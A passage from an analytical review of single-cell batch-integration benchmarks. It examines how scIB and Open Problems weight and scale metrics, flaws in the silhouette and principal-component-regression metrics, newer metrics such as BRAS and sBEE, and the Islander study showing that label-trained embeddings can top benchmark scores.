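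They did test the scaling, by replacing min-max scaling with z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies from the average. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.96 on every task, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

This is good evidence that the choice between those two kinds of scaling hardly affects the broad order, but weak evidence about which method wins. The 590 attempted runs average about 45 per task, and in a ranking of that length, swapping first and second place lowers the correlation by only about 0.0001. A correlation of exactly 0.96 would allow a typical run to move by three or four places. The test also didn't vary the 60/40 weights.

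McCarter's results show what a different split can do, because they include both group scores for each method. On the immune-cell dataset, scANVI scored 0.796 for bio-conservation and 0.721 for batch removal, and ConDo scored 0.750 and 0.777. Applying other weights to these figures gives:

| Weight of bio-conservation | scANVI | ConDo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.774 | 0.758 |
| 0.6 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
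| 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.764 |

The order changes at a weight of about 0.55, so equal weights would have put ConDo ahead. Among the methods for which McCarter lists both group scores on HypoMap, an atlas of the mouse hypothalamus, ConDo comes first if bio-conservation has a weight above 0.46, scVI if the weight is between 0.37 and 0.46, and ComBat if it is below 0.37. The kidney result is less sensitive to the weights, as ConDo also leads there when they are equal.

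### The trade-off in the scIB results

Luecken and colleagues measured the conflict between the batch-removal and bio-conservation metrics by comparing pairs of runs that differed in only one preprocessing step. Rescaling the genes raised the batch-removal score in 79% of comparisons and lowered the bio-conservation score in 72%.

A likely reason is that they rescaled each batch separately. This gives every gene the same mean and variance in every batch, which removes some of the batch effect before the integration method starts. But if one batch contains more B cells than another, the genes active in B cells should have different means in the two batches, and rescaling removes that difference too.

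Under the 60/40 formula, rescaling raises the overall score only if the gain in batch removal is more than 1.5 times the loss in bio-conservation. With equal weights, any gain larger than the loss would be enough. In practice, whether rescaling helped depended on the method.

Selecting the most variable genes raised the overall score in 74% of comparisons, the batch-removal score in 81% and the bio-conservation score in 66%. However, cell-cycle and trajectory conservation tended to be better with the full set of genes. Gains on other bio-conservation metrics outweighed these losses, so even the group score could mislead an analyst who studies cell division.

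SAUCIE, LIGER, BBKNN and Seurat v3 favoured batch removal over bio-conservation, DESC and Conos favoured bio-conservation, and Scanorama and scVI fell in between. The trade-off was especially clear when methods had to merge human and mouse immune cells. LIGER and BBKNN overcame the difference between species but kept only broad cell types apart. One version of Seurat preserved more types but merged neutrophils with several kinds of immature cells. scGen and scANVI preserved biological variation best, but they receive the cell-type labels as input, and most of the score depends on those same labels.

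Luecken and colleagues ranked methods across tasks by averaging their ranks on the real RNA datasets. If a method failed to finish a task, they gave it the rank of the unintegrated data. This rule worsened scGen's average rank. Its corrected gene table came first more often than any other output, but scGen could not process the task with nearly a million cells within four days.

scIB also ranked each method by its best-scoring preprocessing. Most methods had four versions, but LIGER, trVAE, scVI and scANVI cannot take rescaled data and had only two. If a method's versions were equally good and had independent normal errors, picking the best would inflate its score by about 1.0 standard deviation of the error with four versions and 0.6 with two. The actual advantage of having four versions is probably smaller, because versions of one method run on the same data will share much of their error.

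Theis Lab, which hosts the results online, gives no overall score for the DNA-accessibility tasks because it considers their three ways of representing the data too different to average across.

### The Open Problems score

A published ranking goes out of date as new methods appear. In *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis*, Luecken, Gigante and colleagues (2025) described a platform that regularly reruns its benchmarks and lets anyone add methods, datasets or metrics. They note that at least four earlier studies compared integration methods on different datasets and metrics, and suggested different best methods. The platform's integration task takes its design from scIB and uses all of the scIB metrics except trajectory conservation, but combines them differently.

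Open Problems rescales each metric using control methods, so that the best control result becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0. The integration task has seven controls. Two place cells according to their labels, which separates the cell types perfectly and ignores batches. Three shuffle the cells, either completely or only within a batch or cell type. One leaves the data unintegrated, and one embeds each batch separately. The best control on a metric is not necessarily a good integration. On principal component regression, for example, the control that embeds each batch separately scores highest.

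The code on an earlier Open Problems results page, *Batch integration*, then clips scores to the range 0 to 1, counts missing results as 0, and takes the unweighted mean over all datasets and metrics.

An unweighted mean still weights each group of metrics by the number of metrics in it. Eight of the 13 metrics measure bio-conservation and five measure batch removal, a 62/38 split that is almost the same as in scIB. Adding metrics can change this split. *Batch Integration*, by Mueller, Luecken and colleagues, describes a release candidate for version 2.1.0 that has 17 metrics. All four additions are batch metrics, which makes the split 47/53. One of the four had produced no results, so the split among the working metrics is even. If the scoring rule stays the same, the benchmark will have moved from favouring biology to favouring neither group.

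Unlike min-max scaling, scaling by controls doesn't let weak entrants stretch the scale, but the controls then determine how much a raw gain on each metric adds to the final score. In the results from Mueller, Luecken and Strobl, the worst and best controls average 0.709 and 1 on cLISI, but roughly 0 and 1 on ARI. A raw gain of 0.01 on cLISI therefore raises the final score about 3.4 times as much as the same gain on ARI.

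The choice of scale also affects rankings when scores are close. Open Problems' *Batch integration embed*, an earlier version of the task, scored embeddings on ten metrics and three datasets. The eight best entries, from five methods, were within about 0.02 of each other. The leading version of scANVI averaged 0.64 and the best version of ComBat 0.63. ComBat scored a perfect 1.00 on principal component regression but only 0.06 on kBET, although both metrics are supposed to measure batch removal.

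Min-max scaling the 32 entries in that table instead increases scANVI's lead over ComBat from about 0.015 to 0.06. More than half of the increase comes from kBET, where the entries range only from 0.06 to 0.45. ComBat has the lowest kBET score, so scaling reduces it to 0.

### Clipping and missing results

Limiting scaled scores to the range from 0 to 1 keeps one extreme result from distorting the mean. BBKNN's best scaled score on iLISI was 35, far above any control's. The overall score is an average of 78 scores, from 13 metrics on six datasets, and BBKNN produced only 35 of them. Without the limit, its best iLISI score alone would have added 0.45 to its overall score, as much as scoring 1 on all 35.

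The limit also lets developers ignore further losses on a metric where their method already scores below the worst control, because those losses don't lower the aggregate score. On HVG conservation, for example, Scanorama's worst result was −1.53 and SCALEX's was −1.24, and both count as 0. Likewise, beating the best control raises the score no more than matching it does.

Open Problems counts missing results as 0, which is much harsher than the scIB rule. Suppose a method returns a graph and scores 0.80 on every metric that applies to it. Its overall score is 0.80 under the scIB formula, but only 0.36 under Open Problems if, like BBKNN, it has 35 of the 78 results. BBKNN could not have scored above 0.45 on Open Problems, however well it integrated the data.

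A zero can mean that a method ran out of time or memory, or that a metric doesn't apply to its output. mnnCorrect returned only 11 of its 78 results, so its overall score could not exceed 0.14, even though its ARI on those results was the highest of any method other than the controls. The low score is a useful warning for an analyst with a huge dataset, but it might lead someone with a small dataset to wrongly dismiss a method that would suit them well.

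The rule favours methods that output corrected gene tables, because HVG conservation can add up to 0.077 to their score but adds nothing for methods that return only an embedding. A developer could therefore raise an embedding method's score by also outputting a gene table, if the platform scores both outputs. Even a poor table could not lower the method's HVG conservation score, which is already 0.

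### Five methods in three benchmarks

In a vignette (worked example) for the software package beam, *Cross-benchmark meta-analysis*, Mallona (2026) compared the rankings of five older methods in scIB, in Open Problems and in a 2020 benchmark by Hoa Tran and colleagues. The last column gives the consensus Mallona obtained by applying one common rule to all three benchmarks.

| Method | Tran | scIB | Open Problems | Common rule |
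|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmony | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| fastMNN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scanorama | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| LIGER | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

ComBat is last in one benchmark, second in another and first in the third. The average Spearman correlation between the three reported rankings is −0.10, but the pairs differ widely. Calculated from the ranks in the table, the correlation between scIB and Open Problems is 0.6, while Tran's ranking has a correlation of −0.6 with scIB and −0.3 with Open Problems. One might expect scIB and Open Problems to agree more, since Open Problems adopted most of the scIB metrics and almost the same balance between the groups.

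Mallona applies a common rule to all three benchmarks, ranking the five methods on each of four shared metrics (ARI, silhouette, kBET and LISI) and averaging the ranks with equal weights. Agreement between the benchmarks then rises to what Mallona calls moderate. Mallona concludes that much of the disagreement came from the organisers' choices of metrics, scaling and weights, not from the methods.

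The rise in agreement supports this, but the common rule also depends on a choice of weights and metrics. It weights batch removal and bio-conservation equally and leaves out cell-cycle conservation, HVG conservation and principal component regression. These are among ComBat's best metrics, so its fall to last place in the consensus is partly a result of that selection. A common rule makes benchmarks more consistent, but they could still agree on the wrong method.

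Mallona also calculated the smallest change to a single weight that would change the winner in each benchmark under the common rule. Every weight starts at 0.25.

| Benchmark | Winner | New winner | Metric whose weight changes | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Problems | fastMNN | Harmony | Silhouette | 0.114 |
| Tran | Harmony | LIGER | Silhouette | 0.239 |
| scIB | fastMNN | LIGER | LISI | 0.902 |

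In Open Problems, changing one metric's weight by less than half is enough to change the winner. In Tran's benchmark, the change must be almost as large as the whole weight. Mallona treats the change required for scIB as impossible in practice, so no adjustment to a single weight would remove fastMNN's lead there. These figures apply to the four-metric rule and five methods, and the published scores may be more or less sensitive. In these results, fastMNN wins two of the three benchmarks and Harmony leads only in Tran's benchmark and in the consensus, which contradicts Mallona's remark that Harmony consistently ranks first.

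The comparison has other limits, most of which Mallona acknowledges. It omits newer methods such as scVI and scANVI. Mallona had to recompute the overall scores for scIB and Open Problems instead of taking them from a published table. With only five methods, a correlation between two rankings is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the rankings are identical or exactly reversed. The benchmarks also use mostly different datasets, and a method may really be better on some data than on others.

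The human pancreas task allows a fairer test, because Tran's benchmark and scIB both built it from the same five studies. Under the common rule, Harmony ranks first in both, but the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.46. LIGER comes second in Tran's version and ties for last in scIB's, while fastMNN moves from fourth to second. The weights and source studies were the same, so they cannot explain these differences. The remaining possible causes are steps before averaging, such as how each team prepared the cells, which settings it gave the methods and how it computed the metrics.

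## Silhouette and regression metrics: components that can reward poor integration

Two of the five batch-removal metrics in scIB, batch silhouette and principal component regression, can give high scores to poor integrations. Changing the weights does not fix the metrics themselves. Their effect on a ranking depends on how many other metrics are in the average and how close the methods' scores are.

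### How silhouette came to measure batch mixing

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw published the silhouette in 1987 as a way to judge clusters. For each point, a is the mean distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b is the mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette of the point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 when its own cluster is much nearer than any other, about 0 when two clusters overlap, and negative when another cluster is nearer. The average over all points helps an analyst decide how many clusters to look for. For example, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, simulated three clusters and had an algorithm divide the points into two, three or four. The average was highest, at 0.78, when the points were divided into three.

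Integration benchmarks use the silhouette differently. Their clusters come from labels people assigned to the cells, not from an algorithm, and they compare embeddings instead of different clusterings of one embedding. To measure bio-conservation, a benchmark treats each cell type as a cluster and rescales the average silhouette s to (s + 1)/2.

To measure batch removal, scIB treats each batch as a cluster. The batches should overlap, so the best value of the silhouette width s is 0, and each cell scores 1 − |s|. scIB calculates this separately for each cell type and then averages over the types. Otherwise, a batch with many B cells would seem separate from a batch with few, even if there were no batch effect.

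The silhouette is highest for compact, round, well-separated clusters, but a cluster's shape in an embedding has little to do with biology. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated three embeddings that they considered equally good at separating two cell types, and the cell-type silhouette ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. Three other arrangements all scored 0.65, although they looked completely different and one had strong batch effects.

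### The nearest-cluster problem

Batch silhouette is also flawed because b depends only on the nearest other batch, so a cell scores well if its batch overlaps with one other batch, however far away the rest are.

The following invented example has four batches of equal size, all containing the same single cell type, and cells in the same batch are on average 1 unit apart. When no other batch is nearer to a cell than its own, 1 − |s| simplifies to a/b.

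| Embedding | Distance to nearest other batch | Mean distance to all other batches | Batch silhouette | Score using the mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four batches overlap | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four are slightly shifted | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Two overlapping pairs, far apart | 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| All four are far apart | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the third row, each batch overlaps with its partner and is 10 units from the other two. Batch silhouette gives this embedding a perfect score, the same as for complete integration and higher than for the second row, where the batches nearly coincide.

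Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the same pattern when they simulated four samples of one cell type and moved groups of samples further apart. Batch silhouette was 0.98 with no batch effect, 0.96 with a mild one and 0.98 with a strong one.

Real datasets often have this structure. A laboratory usually processes several samples, which tend to resemble each other more than samples from elsewhere. Each sample may therefore overlap with another from the same laboratory before integration.

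### Tests on bone marrow, lung and breast data

Rautenstrauch and Ohler noticed the problem in data from a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 machine learning conference. The organisers had deliberately collected bone marrow samples from several donors at each of several sites, and the samples differed more between sites than between donors at the same site. Rautenstrauch and Ohler took four samples from two sites and prepared four versions of the data: one without integration, one with a weak correction, and two integrated with their own method, liam, at different strengths. They also compared unintegrated, weakly corrected and published versions of two large atlases, using only healthy tissue.

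| Data | Cells | Batch silhouette | Cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples | 24,704 | Wrong order, with higher scores for some worse versions | Almost equal for no integration and weak correction |
| Human Lung Cell Atlas | 584,944 | Right order, but small differences | Similar for weak correction and the published version |
| Human Breast Cell Atlas | 51,367 | Reversed order, with the worst version first | Right order |

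The full bone marrow dataset, with 69,249 cells, gave the same results as the four samples.

Without a ground truth, the correct order for real data is partly a judgement, but two other metrics, ARI and a version of iLISI calculated within each cell type, matched the expected order. Rautenstrauch and Ohler also simulated gene counts with batch effects of known strength, and those two metrics ranked the simulations correctly. The breast atlas has only limited batch effects, so choosing the wrong version there might do less harm than in the bone marrow data.

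Open Problems' published results for its latest release candidate show a similar disagreement. The unintegrated data rank above the integration methods Harmony and scANVI on batch silhouette, but below both on iLISI and kBET, which measure batch mixing among each cell's neighbours.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals, up to April 2025, that had used silhouette to evaluate batch removal. The total across all publishers is probably much higher. Many of these papers will have used other metrics as well, so the count doesn't measure how many reached a wrong conclusion.

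Some developers already had doubts about silhouette in 2021, when *iMAP*, a paper introducing an integration method, argued that the metric evaluates whole clusters and cannot reliably show whether batches mix locally. The paper instead gave priority to kBET and the measure underlying iLISI.

### BRAS and its limits

Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose replacing it with batch-removal-adapted silhouette, or BRAS. In BRAS, b is the mean distance to the cells in all other batches, as in the last column of the invented example. They also replace straight-line distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two points from the origin, because this separated good and bad integrations more clearly. BRAS put all their real and simulated gene-expression datasets in the expected order.

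BRAS still measures average distance, so it is less sensitive than iLISI to which batches are in a cell's immediate neighbourhood. The two kinds of metric gave noticeably different scores on the lung atlas. BRAS can also be misleading if donors have different mixtures of cells.

Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) point out in *VampPrior Unleashed* that BRAS is close to 1 even when an embedding scatters cells at random, because each cell is then about as far from its own batch as from the others, making a and b nearly equal. Bio-conservation metrics can detect this loss of structure, and Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend using them alongside any batch-removal metric.

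Stirn and colleagues modified scVI so that its embedding forms more distinct clusters. The modified version scored lower than standard scVI on BRAS in all six Open Problems datasets, but higher on kBET in five and at least as high on iLISI in all six. Stirn and colleagues suggest that standard scVI gets its higher BRAS scores by discarding biological structure.

That is possible, but standard scVI's embeddings still had considerable structure. On the kidney dataset, its NMI, which measures how well clusters match the cell-type labels, was 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the modified version. The random embedding shows that BRAS can reward a loss of structure, but it doesn't show that this explains scVI's scores.

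### Principal component regression

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, called principal components. For each component, a regression gives R², the fraction of its variation that can be predicted from a cell's batch. The metric multiplies R² by the component's variance and adds up the results:

variance explained by batch = Σ variance of component i × R² of component i

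The score is the fraction by which this total falls during integration. For example, if batch explains 20% of the variation before integration and 2% after, the score is 0.90.

But the total also falls if a method destroys the biological variation along with the batch effect. Stirn and colleagues note that random numbers from a normal distribution would get a nearly perfect score, since such an embedding contains no information about the cells, including their batches.

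The control methods in the Open Problems results confirm this. On principal component regression, a control that randomly shuffles all the cells ranks fourth of 25 entries, ahead of scVI, Harmony and scANVI, while a control that groups the cells perfectly by type ranks 15th. This is probably because the batches contain different proportions of each type, so a cell's batch helps to predict its type. A method that preserves the types also preserves this connection, and loses points for it.

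The second-placed entry is the control that runs a separate principal component analysis on each batch. This normally centres each batch at zero, so all batches have the same mean. The regression detects only differences between means, so it shows almost no batch effect, even though the batches no longer share a coordinate system.

Stirn and colleagues left this metric out of their evaluation. It has a theoretical flaw, and they also found that its scores varied so much between methods that it largely determined the batch-removal ranking. In an unscaled average, a metric with a wide range has more influence than one with a narrow range, even if their weights are equal.

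These are good reasons, but Stirn and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, so it is worth calculating how much the choice could have mattered.

### How far a faulty metric can move the aggregate score

If a metric has weight w and overrates a method by e, the aggregate score is too high by w × e. In scIB, each of the five batch-removal metrics has a weight of 0.08, so one faulty metric can change a method's score by at most 0.08. It can change the gap between two methods by up to 0.16 if it gives 1 to a method that should get 0 and 0 to one that should get 1.

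In McCarter's seven-metric ranking, batch silhouette is one of three batch-removal metrics and has a weight of 0.133. scANVI led ConDo by about 0.005 on the immune-cell dataset, so an error of 0.04 in either method's scaled batch silhouette would have been enough to reverse their order. *ScDiVa* (2026), which introduces a model of single-cell data, uses a silhouette as its entire batch score, so no other batch metric can offset an error.

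Min-max scaling can make a small error much larger. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulation, the batch silhouette score was 0.02 higher for the strong batch effect than for the mild one. With a weight of 0.08 and no scaling, this difference adds 0.0016 to the aggregate score. If those were the highest and lowest scores in the pool, scaling would increase the difference to 1 and add 0.08 to the aggregate.

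Stirn and colleagues averaged four batch-removal metrics. Principal component regression would have been a fifth, with a weight of 0.08. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows how much higher standard scVI's regression score would have to be than the modified version's for standard scVI to win overall instead.

| Dataset | Lead of the modified version without the metric | Difference in regression score needed to reverse it |
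|---|---|---|
| Tabula Sapiens | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| HypoMap | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| GTEx | 0.021 | 0.27 |
| Immune cells | 0.046 | 0.55 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.052 | 0.62 |
| Mouse pancreas | 0.067 | 0.82 |

Including the metric could easily have changed the winner on Tabula Sapiens, but only a very large difference on that metric could have changed it on the last three datasets. Dropping the metric therefore matters more for the claim that the modified version improves the total on every dataset than for the claim that it usually does.

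The evaluation still relies heavily on silhouettes. BRAS and two of the five bio-conservation metrics use them, and the three have a combined weight of 0.34. On the kidney dataset, the two bio-conservation silhouettes account for about 0.020 of the 0.052 improvement. The modified version encourages compact clusters, so some of that gain may come from the clusters' shape. The matches between clusters and cell-type labels also improved, but Stirn and colleagues found those clusters with k-means, which also works best when clusters are round.

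### The sBEE evaluation and changes to the benchmarks

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE*, Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026) tested batch metrics on simulations that each isolate one difficulty, such as batches of unequal composition, cell types that only some batches contain, or clusters of different shapes. Their code repository lists iLISI, silhouette, kBET and graph connectivity as the existing metrics in the comparison. They identified conditions under which each metric succeeds or fails, and argue that this helps explain why benchmarks often report conflicting rankings.

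They then designed a new metric, sBEE (single-cell Batch Effect Evaluator), which has two parts, according to the documentation page *scib_metrics.sbee*. The first checks whether a cell is closer to cells of the same type in its own batch than to those in other batches. The second compares the batch proportions among a cell's neighbours of the same type with the overall batch proportions for that type. In the invented example with two separate pairs, the second part would detect the problem because each neighbourhood would contain only two of the four batches.

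sBEE combines the parts with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Scores of 1.0 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18, so doing well on one part does much less to make up for failing the other.

Myradov and colleagues report that sBEE remained reliable in situations where existing metrics failed, but they designed both the metric and the tests, so an evaluation by another group would be stronger evidence. sBEE's definition also covers only batch mixing, so an embedding that scatters all cells at random should still score highly. Like BRAS, it needs to be used alongside bio-conservation metrics.

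According to its *Changelog*, scib-metrics, a widely used package for computing these scores, added BRAS in June 2025 and made it the default in place of batch silhouette in July. The July version also turned off min-max scaling by default, and the package added sBEE in July 2026. Aggregate scores from older and newer versions may therefore not be comparable, even if the method and the data are the same.

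Other work still uses the old metrics. The Open Problems release candidate includes both batch silhouette and principal component regression. *MoDaH achieves rate optimal batch correction* (2025) and *Robust integration of single-cell datasets with imbalanced modality composition* (2026) both use 1 − |s| without the BRAS correction, the latter as one of four batch-removal metrics.

These choices affect practical decisions. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* used a min-max scaled total to select scANVI as its main integration method. Its five batch-removal metrics included BRAS and principal component regression, which it left out for BBKNN.

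### Misranking and exploitation

The tests of batch silhouette show that it can misrank finished integrations, so an analyst who relies on it may choose a worse one even if no developer has tried to raise the score. The controls show the same problem with principal component regression, since nobody designed the random shuffle to score well.

Neither result shows that a developer has exploited these flaws, deliberately or by accident. One could test for this by tuning the same method twice, once with the suspect metric in the aggregate score and once without it. If the version tuned with the metric scored higher on it but had stronger batch effects or less biological structure by an independent measure, tuning would have exploited the flaw. None of these studies did this.

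Developers can exploit a flaw in a metric without noticing it. The February 2025 entries in the changelog mention that scvi-tools, the software package that includes scVI, has an "autotune" function that uses the aggregate scores from scib-metrics. An automatic search that keeps the highest-scoring settings would also keep those that score well because of a faulty metric.

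## Islander: a network trained on cell labels that tops the metrics

In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* (2025), Wang, Leskovec and Regev deliberately built a method that earns high integration scores but produces embeddings that biologists should not use. The method, Islander, is a small neural network trained to predict each cell's type. It beat every established method in their comparison.

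### How a classifier produces islands

Islander has three layers. The first two reduce a cell's gene activity to 128 numbers and then to 16, and the third turns those 16 into a probability for each cell type in the dataset. Training adjusts the network to make the type that experts assigned to each cell more probable. Wang and colleagues also trained it on blends of two cells with blended labels, a standard technique called mixup. They then used the 16 numbers as the embedding.

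The third layer can only take weighted sums of the 16 numbers, so it cannot tell two cell types apart unless the earlier layers put them in different places. The further apart the types are, the more confident the predictions can be and the lower the training error. Training therefore pulls cells with the same label together and pushes cells with different labels apart, until each type forms a tight cluster, or island.

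Differences between cells with the same label don't help the network predict that label, so nothing in the training preserves them. These differences include biological variation and batch effects. Two B cells from different laboratories have the same label, so training moves them to the same island even though batch is not an input to the network.

This raises both groups of metrics at once. The clusters match the labels, which raises bio-conservation metrics such as NMI, ARI and cell-type silhouette. Little remains within each island to separate the batches, which raises batch-removal metrics such as kBET. The usual conflict between the two groups mostly disappears, because a method can discard all variation that the labels omit and lose almost nothing on these metrics.

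The training also doesn't specify which islands should be close together. Mistaking one kind of fibroblast (a cell that builds connective tissue) for another counts as large an error in training as mistaking it for a neuron.

### Scores on 11 atlases

Wang and colleagues trained a separate Islander on each of 11 human cell atlases, which together contain more than 3.5 million cells from organs such as the brain, heart and skin. They compared it with 13 other embedding methods. Three were general dimension-reduction methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), and eight were integration methods, including scVI, scANVI and BBKNN. The other two, Geneformer and scGPT, were foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many other cells. Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for the integration methods around the recommended defaults.

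They scored the embeddings on 12 metrics from scib-metrics, with the usual 60/40 weights. Islander had the highest overall score on all 11 atlases. The most detailed results are for an atlas of the fetal lung, with 71,752 cells, 29 batches and 144 cell types. Islander scored 0.757 there, and the best baselines, scANVI and scPoli, scored 0.657.

| Metric | Uses cell-type labels | Atlas authors' own embedding | Best of the 13 baselines | Islander |
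|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated labels | Yes | 0.575 | 0.661 | 0.818 |
| NMI, Leiden clusters | Yes | 0.844 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| ARI, Leiden clusters | Yes | 0.561 | 0.756 | 1.000 |
| NMI, k-means clusters | Yes | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| ARI, k-means clusters | Yes | 0.347 | 0.313 | 0.449 |
| Cell-type silhouette | Yes | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.793 |
| cLISI | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| kBET | Yes | 0.780 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
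| Graph connectivity | Yes | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Batch silhouette | Yes | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| iLISI | No | 0.070 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| Principal component regression | No | 0.000 | 0.681 | 0.240 |

The paper says that Islander beat the baselines "across all 12 metrics", but this is true only of the overall score. In the fetal lung atlas, Islander leads on eight metrics, ties on cLISI and trails on three batch-removal metrics. Two of those three, iLISI and principal component regression, are the only metrics in the set that don't use cell-type labels.

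The ten label-based metrics have a combined weight of 0.84, compared with 0.64 in the original scIB score, because this metric set leaves out scIB's three label-free measures of bio-conservation: cell-cycle, HVG and trajectory conservation.

Changing the group weights would have done little to reduce Islander's lead. scVI, the best baseline for batch removal, scored 0.666 on that group against Islander's 0.616, but only 0.569 on bio-conservation against Islander's 0.851. scVI would overtake Islander only if bio-conservation were weighted below about 0.15.

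### Broken continua and changing neighbours

The original study of the fetal lung found several subtypes of fibroblast, which form a continuum in its embedding. Islander puts each subtype on a separate island. The original embedding also shows the cells' week-by-week development, which Islander obscures.

The evidence for both kinds of damage comes mainly from plots, which benchmark designers hoped to stop relying on. The damage to developmental order is also harder to interpret because the batches in this atlas correspond to developmental stages. Any method that mixes batches thoroughly will remove some of the differences between stages, whether or not it forms islands.

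Repeated training gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues trained Islander three times on the fetal lung data and got nearly equal overall scores of 0.757, 0.751 and 0.756. Each time, they listed the five cell types nearest to the airway fibroblasts. The three lists included 14 different cell types, so only one type appeared on more than one list. Some of the neighbours were immune cells, such as natural killer cells.

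A biologist who took closeness in one of these embeddings as a sign of shared origin or function would therefore draw different conclusions from each run. The scores stayed the same because the label-based metrics measure whether each island contains the right cells and hardly depend on how the islands are arranged.

### Scoring with coarser labels

Wang and colleagues then scored the same fetal lung embeddings with 14 broad cell types instead of 144 narrow ones. Islander's best run fell to 0.523, below PCA at 0.557 and scVI at 0.701.

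The drop occurs because each broad type now covers several islands. In that run, graph connectivity fell from 0.970 to 0.364 because cells with the same broad label no longer form one connected piece. ARI with Leiden clusters fell from 1.000 to 0.321 because the clusters still match the narrow types.

This test detects Islander, but it doesn't reliably separate good embeddings from bad ones. The atlas's embedding, which Wang and colleagues use as their example of preserved structure, scored 0.508, slightly below Islander. The test works only because Islander was trained on the narrow labels. A developer who knew a benchmark used broad labels could train on those instead.

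### scGraph and its biases

Wang and colleagues propose an additional metric, scGraph, which measures whether an embedding keeps the right cell types close together. It needs a reference for how similar the types are, and it takes this from within each batch, where batch effects cannot distort the comparison. The calculation has four steps:

1. In each batch, run PCA and find the centre of each cell type, ignoring the most extreme 5% of cells on either side.
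2. Measure the distances between these centres, normalise them, and average them over the batches. This gives the consensus graph. A batch doesn't need to contain every type.
3. Measure the distances between the centres of the same types in the embedding.
4. For each type, calculate the correlation between its distances in the embedding and its distances in the consensus graph, giving more weight to nearby types. The score is the average over all types and ranges from −1 to 1.

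If airway fibroblasts are close to other fibroblasts and far from B cells in most batches, an embedding that keeps them that way scores well. Islander arranges its islands almost arbitrarily, so its correlation should be close to 0. It scored −0.011 on the fetal lung atlas, where the other methods scored between 0.331 and 0.693, and it had the lowest score on each of the 11 atlases.

The result depends on how one calculates scGraph. A version based on log-transformed gene counts did not clearly flag the islands. In an example in Genentech's *Islander* code repository, Islander scores 0.160 and Geneformer 0.498, but giving all distances equal weight reverses the order, with correlations of 0.847 for Islander and 0.799 for Geneformer. Wang and colleagues refined the metric on the fetal lung atlas, where they already knew that Islander's embedding was bad, so Islander's low scores on the other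 ten atlases are better evidence that scGraph works.

They acknowledge several biases in scGraph. Its reference comes from PCA, so it may favour embeddings that resemble PCA. It also tends to favour embeddings with more dimensions, and it may favour methods that influenced the labels. For example, BBKNN had the highest score on the fetal lung atlas, whose authors had used it to integrate and label the cells. Because scGraph compares only the centres of cell types, it cannot detect damage within a type. It also assumes that cells with similar functions should be close together, which may not always be true.

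scGraph also does not measure batch removal. When Wang and colleagues retrained the methods on the 31,020 fibroblasts alone, plain PCA, which corrects no batch effects, had the highest scGraph score at 0.452. BBKNN, which had previously ranked first, scored 0.075, ahead of only Islander. They recommend using scGraph alongside the scIB metrics, and relying more on scIB when the differences between batches are purely technical.

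### The label-leakage objection

An obvious objection is that Islander trains on the same labels that the metrics use for scoring, which is a form of label leakage. Wang and colleagues say openly that they trained it on all the cells "to maximize overfitting", and in their code they named the setting for the embedding's width "leakage". If Islander wins only because of this leakage, its scores might show that the comparison was unfair, not that the metrics are flawed.

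The fetal lung results partly support the objection. On all eight metrics that Islander wins outright, the best of the 13 baselines is scGen or scPoli, which also use cell-type labels. The best overall score among methods that don't use labels is scVI's 0.608, so labels seem to give a large advantage on these metrics.

Islander isn't the only method that uses the cell labels involved in scoring. Of the published methods in the comparison, scANVI, scGen, scPoli and a fine-tuned version of scGPT also use them. Luecken and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods "must be considered separately" in the trade-off between batch removal and bio-conservation, but they kept scGen and scANVI in the same ranking, marked with an asterisk. A separate ranking would be fairer to scVI, but Islander would still lead the methods that use labels by 0.100.

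People do not always separate the two kinds of method. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* chose scANVI based on an evaluation in which label-based metrics had a combined weight of 0.84, the same as in the Islander study.

*A benchmark of semi-supervised scRNA-seq integration methods in real-world scenarios* (Shen, He and Guan, 2026) compares five methods that use labels with five that don't, on six datasets, to test how much the advantage depends on having the right labels. When the methods received the same labels that the metrics used, scANVI's bio-conservation score was 6.45% higher on average than that of scVI, the method it extends. scGen's was 8.04% higher than scVI's.

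They then introduced more realistic errors by changing or removing labels where similar cell types meet. In a lung dataset where this affected about a quarter of the cells, scANVI's overall score was 7.55% below scVI's and scGen's was 22.12% below. Across all the tests with imperfect labels, no method that used labels consistently beat the best one that didn't.

Leakage would explain this, but wrong labels would also harm a method whose scores were fair. scANVI still outperformed scVI when 70% of the labels were missing at random, so it must gain something from labels beyond memorising the one given for each cell.

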